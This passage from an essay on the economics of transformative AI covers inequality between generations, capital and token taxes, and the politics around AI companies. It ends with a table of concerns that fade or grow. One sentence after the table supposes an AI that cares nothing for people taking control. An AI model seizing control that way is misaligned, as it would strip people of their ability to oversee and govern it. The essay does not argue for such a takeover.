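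Scott Alexander accepts much of Laine's reasoning but doubts the outcome it predicts. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, he suggests that inequality between generations might exceed that between today's rich and poor. If investments grew a thousandfold in the first year, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million by the next year. After a thousand years of investing, everyone alive today would be vastly richer than people born later. That would refute the claim that today's poor stay at the bottom, but society would still be very unequal.

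Alexander also thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax large fortunes enough to make them grow more slowly than the economy. Voters might tolerate immortal billionaires less once the economy no longer needed them to run companies. Laine is more pessimistic, citing Walter Scheidel's finding in *The Great Leveler* that large reductions in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice. But all those societies still needed people to work hard and invest, which limited how much they could redistribute. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove much of this limit, as long as democracy lasted.

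Alexander returned to the subject in January 2026 in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He wrote that only a "tiny shoreline" of possible futures lies between human extinction and abundance for all, and that even if a few people owned nearly everything, some would be generous. Laine's own figures support the idea that such gifts could keep everyone comfortable. American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times before giving away 1% of it could provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth, which would not take long if the economy doubled every few months.

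A reader on LessWrong replied that nobody knows whether the rich would stay generous to distant strangers through such a large cultural change. Someone who lives on gifts also has no way to insist on them. Laine has since said his main worry was that powerful institutions would have less reason to care about people, and that people would have less power to change them. He was less concerned with personal savings or inequality between people, and Alexander's answer barely addresses his main worry.

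### Who could tax the new wealth

Trammell and Patel propose a high and progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide. They admit that owners could easily move their capital. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries, one country raises its tax, and the investor sends all new investment to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the investor's holdings in the low-tax country become twice as large as those in the high-tax country in about a decade. If it earns 100% a year, this takes at most a year.

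Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax could hurt workers. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax means that machines have to earn 10% before tax, so people build fewer machines and wages fall. This objection is strong while most people live on wages, but it weakens as wages shrink, because a payment funded by the tax could then be worth more than the wages it cost. Governments might therefore want to design such a tax early but raise it gradually.

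Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare many such proposals in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They expect computers and robots to be the scarcest input in an automated economy, so most income would go to their owners. They conclude that giving everyone some capital, or funding a basic income by taxing capital, is most likely to reduce inequality lastingly. In Wossnig's simulations, taxes on wealth reduce the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, while an income tax and basic income hardly change it. These findings are compatible, because a basic income can make incomes more equal without changing who owns the machines.

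Wossnig also finds that the right tax depends on where the owners live. America could tax the owners of its AI companies directly. Britain would pay licence fees to foreign owners, and a British wealth tax could not reach them. It would therefore have to tax the fees before they left the country. In his model, foreigners eventually own about 70% of the capital in such a country. If a British government waited for superintelligence to solve the problem, it might have much less left to tax.

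### What politics did as powerful AI came closer

By 2026, American politicians and businesspeople were arguing about such taxes. Wossnig reports that the investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal charge on each token, the small unit of text that AI systems process. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, included a token tax in a plan to help displaced workers, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a tax on the energy that data centres use. Dario Amodei suggested a 3% levy on revenue from AI models.

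Critics replied that a company could change how it counts tokens, and that taxing American providers would help foreign ones. Token prices also fall too quickly for a fixed tax. A $1 tax adds 10% when a million tokens cost $10, but 2,000% if the price falls 200-fold in a year to five cents, as one critic says it has been doing. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, avoided that problem by proposing a surcharge of 10% of the price, with the money set aside for displaced workers.

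The most politically prominent AI issue has been whether to build data centres. Mounk thinks this is mainly because people don't want one near their homes, just as they often oppose new housing. He and Williams agreed that these fights were not the important ones. Other fights were about AI itself. Mowshowitz's newsletter mentioned lawsuits intended to make AI companies stop, and a protest at Anthropic on the day it went public.

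Companies also decided who would benefit. OpenAI had once capped its investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with any further profit going to a nonprofit. Alexander considered this about as responsible as an AI company could be. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this cap with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of them. If OpenAI became as valuable as its founders hoped, that change could matter more than many national budgets.

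These events show that people have stayed interested in politics as powerful AI has come closer. They have made AI part of existing arguments about tax, jobs and building, and have started new ones. But this is no evidence about what will happen after superintelligence arrives. In the 1850s Americans argued more and more fiercely about whether slavery could spread to Kansas and other western territories. Abolition in 1865 made that question pointless, but Americans went on arguing about the rights of Black Americans for generations.

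### Which concerns would fade and which would grow

| Concern | Likely course | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for one's own old age | Fades | Everyone has a secure share of the new wealth |
| Training for a particular job | Fades | Machines do nearly all paid work |
| Public debt | Fades | Output grows faster than interest, and governments can tax AI income |
| Climate change | Persists for decades | Removing carbon dioxide takes time, and some losses are permanent |
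| Abortion, religion and borders | Persist | People with different values still live under shared laws |
| Ownership of companies and computing power | Grows | Capital earns most income, and property rights survive |
| Taxing capital across borders | Grows | Several states remain and compete for investment |
| Citizenship and migration | Grow | States share AI wealth mainly with their own citizens |
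| Control of armies, police and the AI that runs them | Grows | The first arrangement is hard to reverse |

If an AI that cared nothing for people took control, almost every concern in the table would become pointless, including those expected to become more important. But this would happen only after people had failed to prevent the takeover. If AI progressed slowly, none of these concerns would fade soon, and a government that had neglected its pensions or schools would regret it.

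The rows also depend on each other. Saving for old age becomes less important only if people settle ownership and tax in a way that gives everyone a secure share. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2040 therefore has a reason to care less about the size of a pension fund and more about whether ordinary people own part of the companies the fund invests in.
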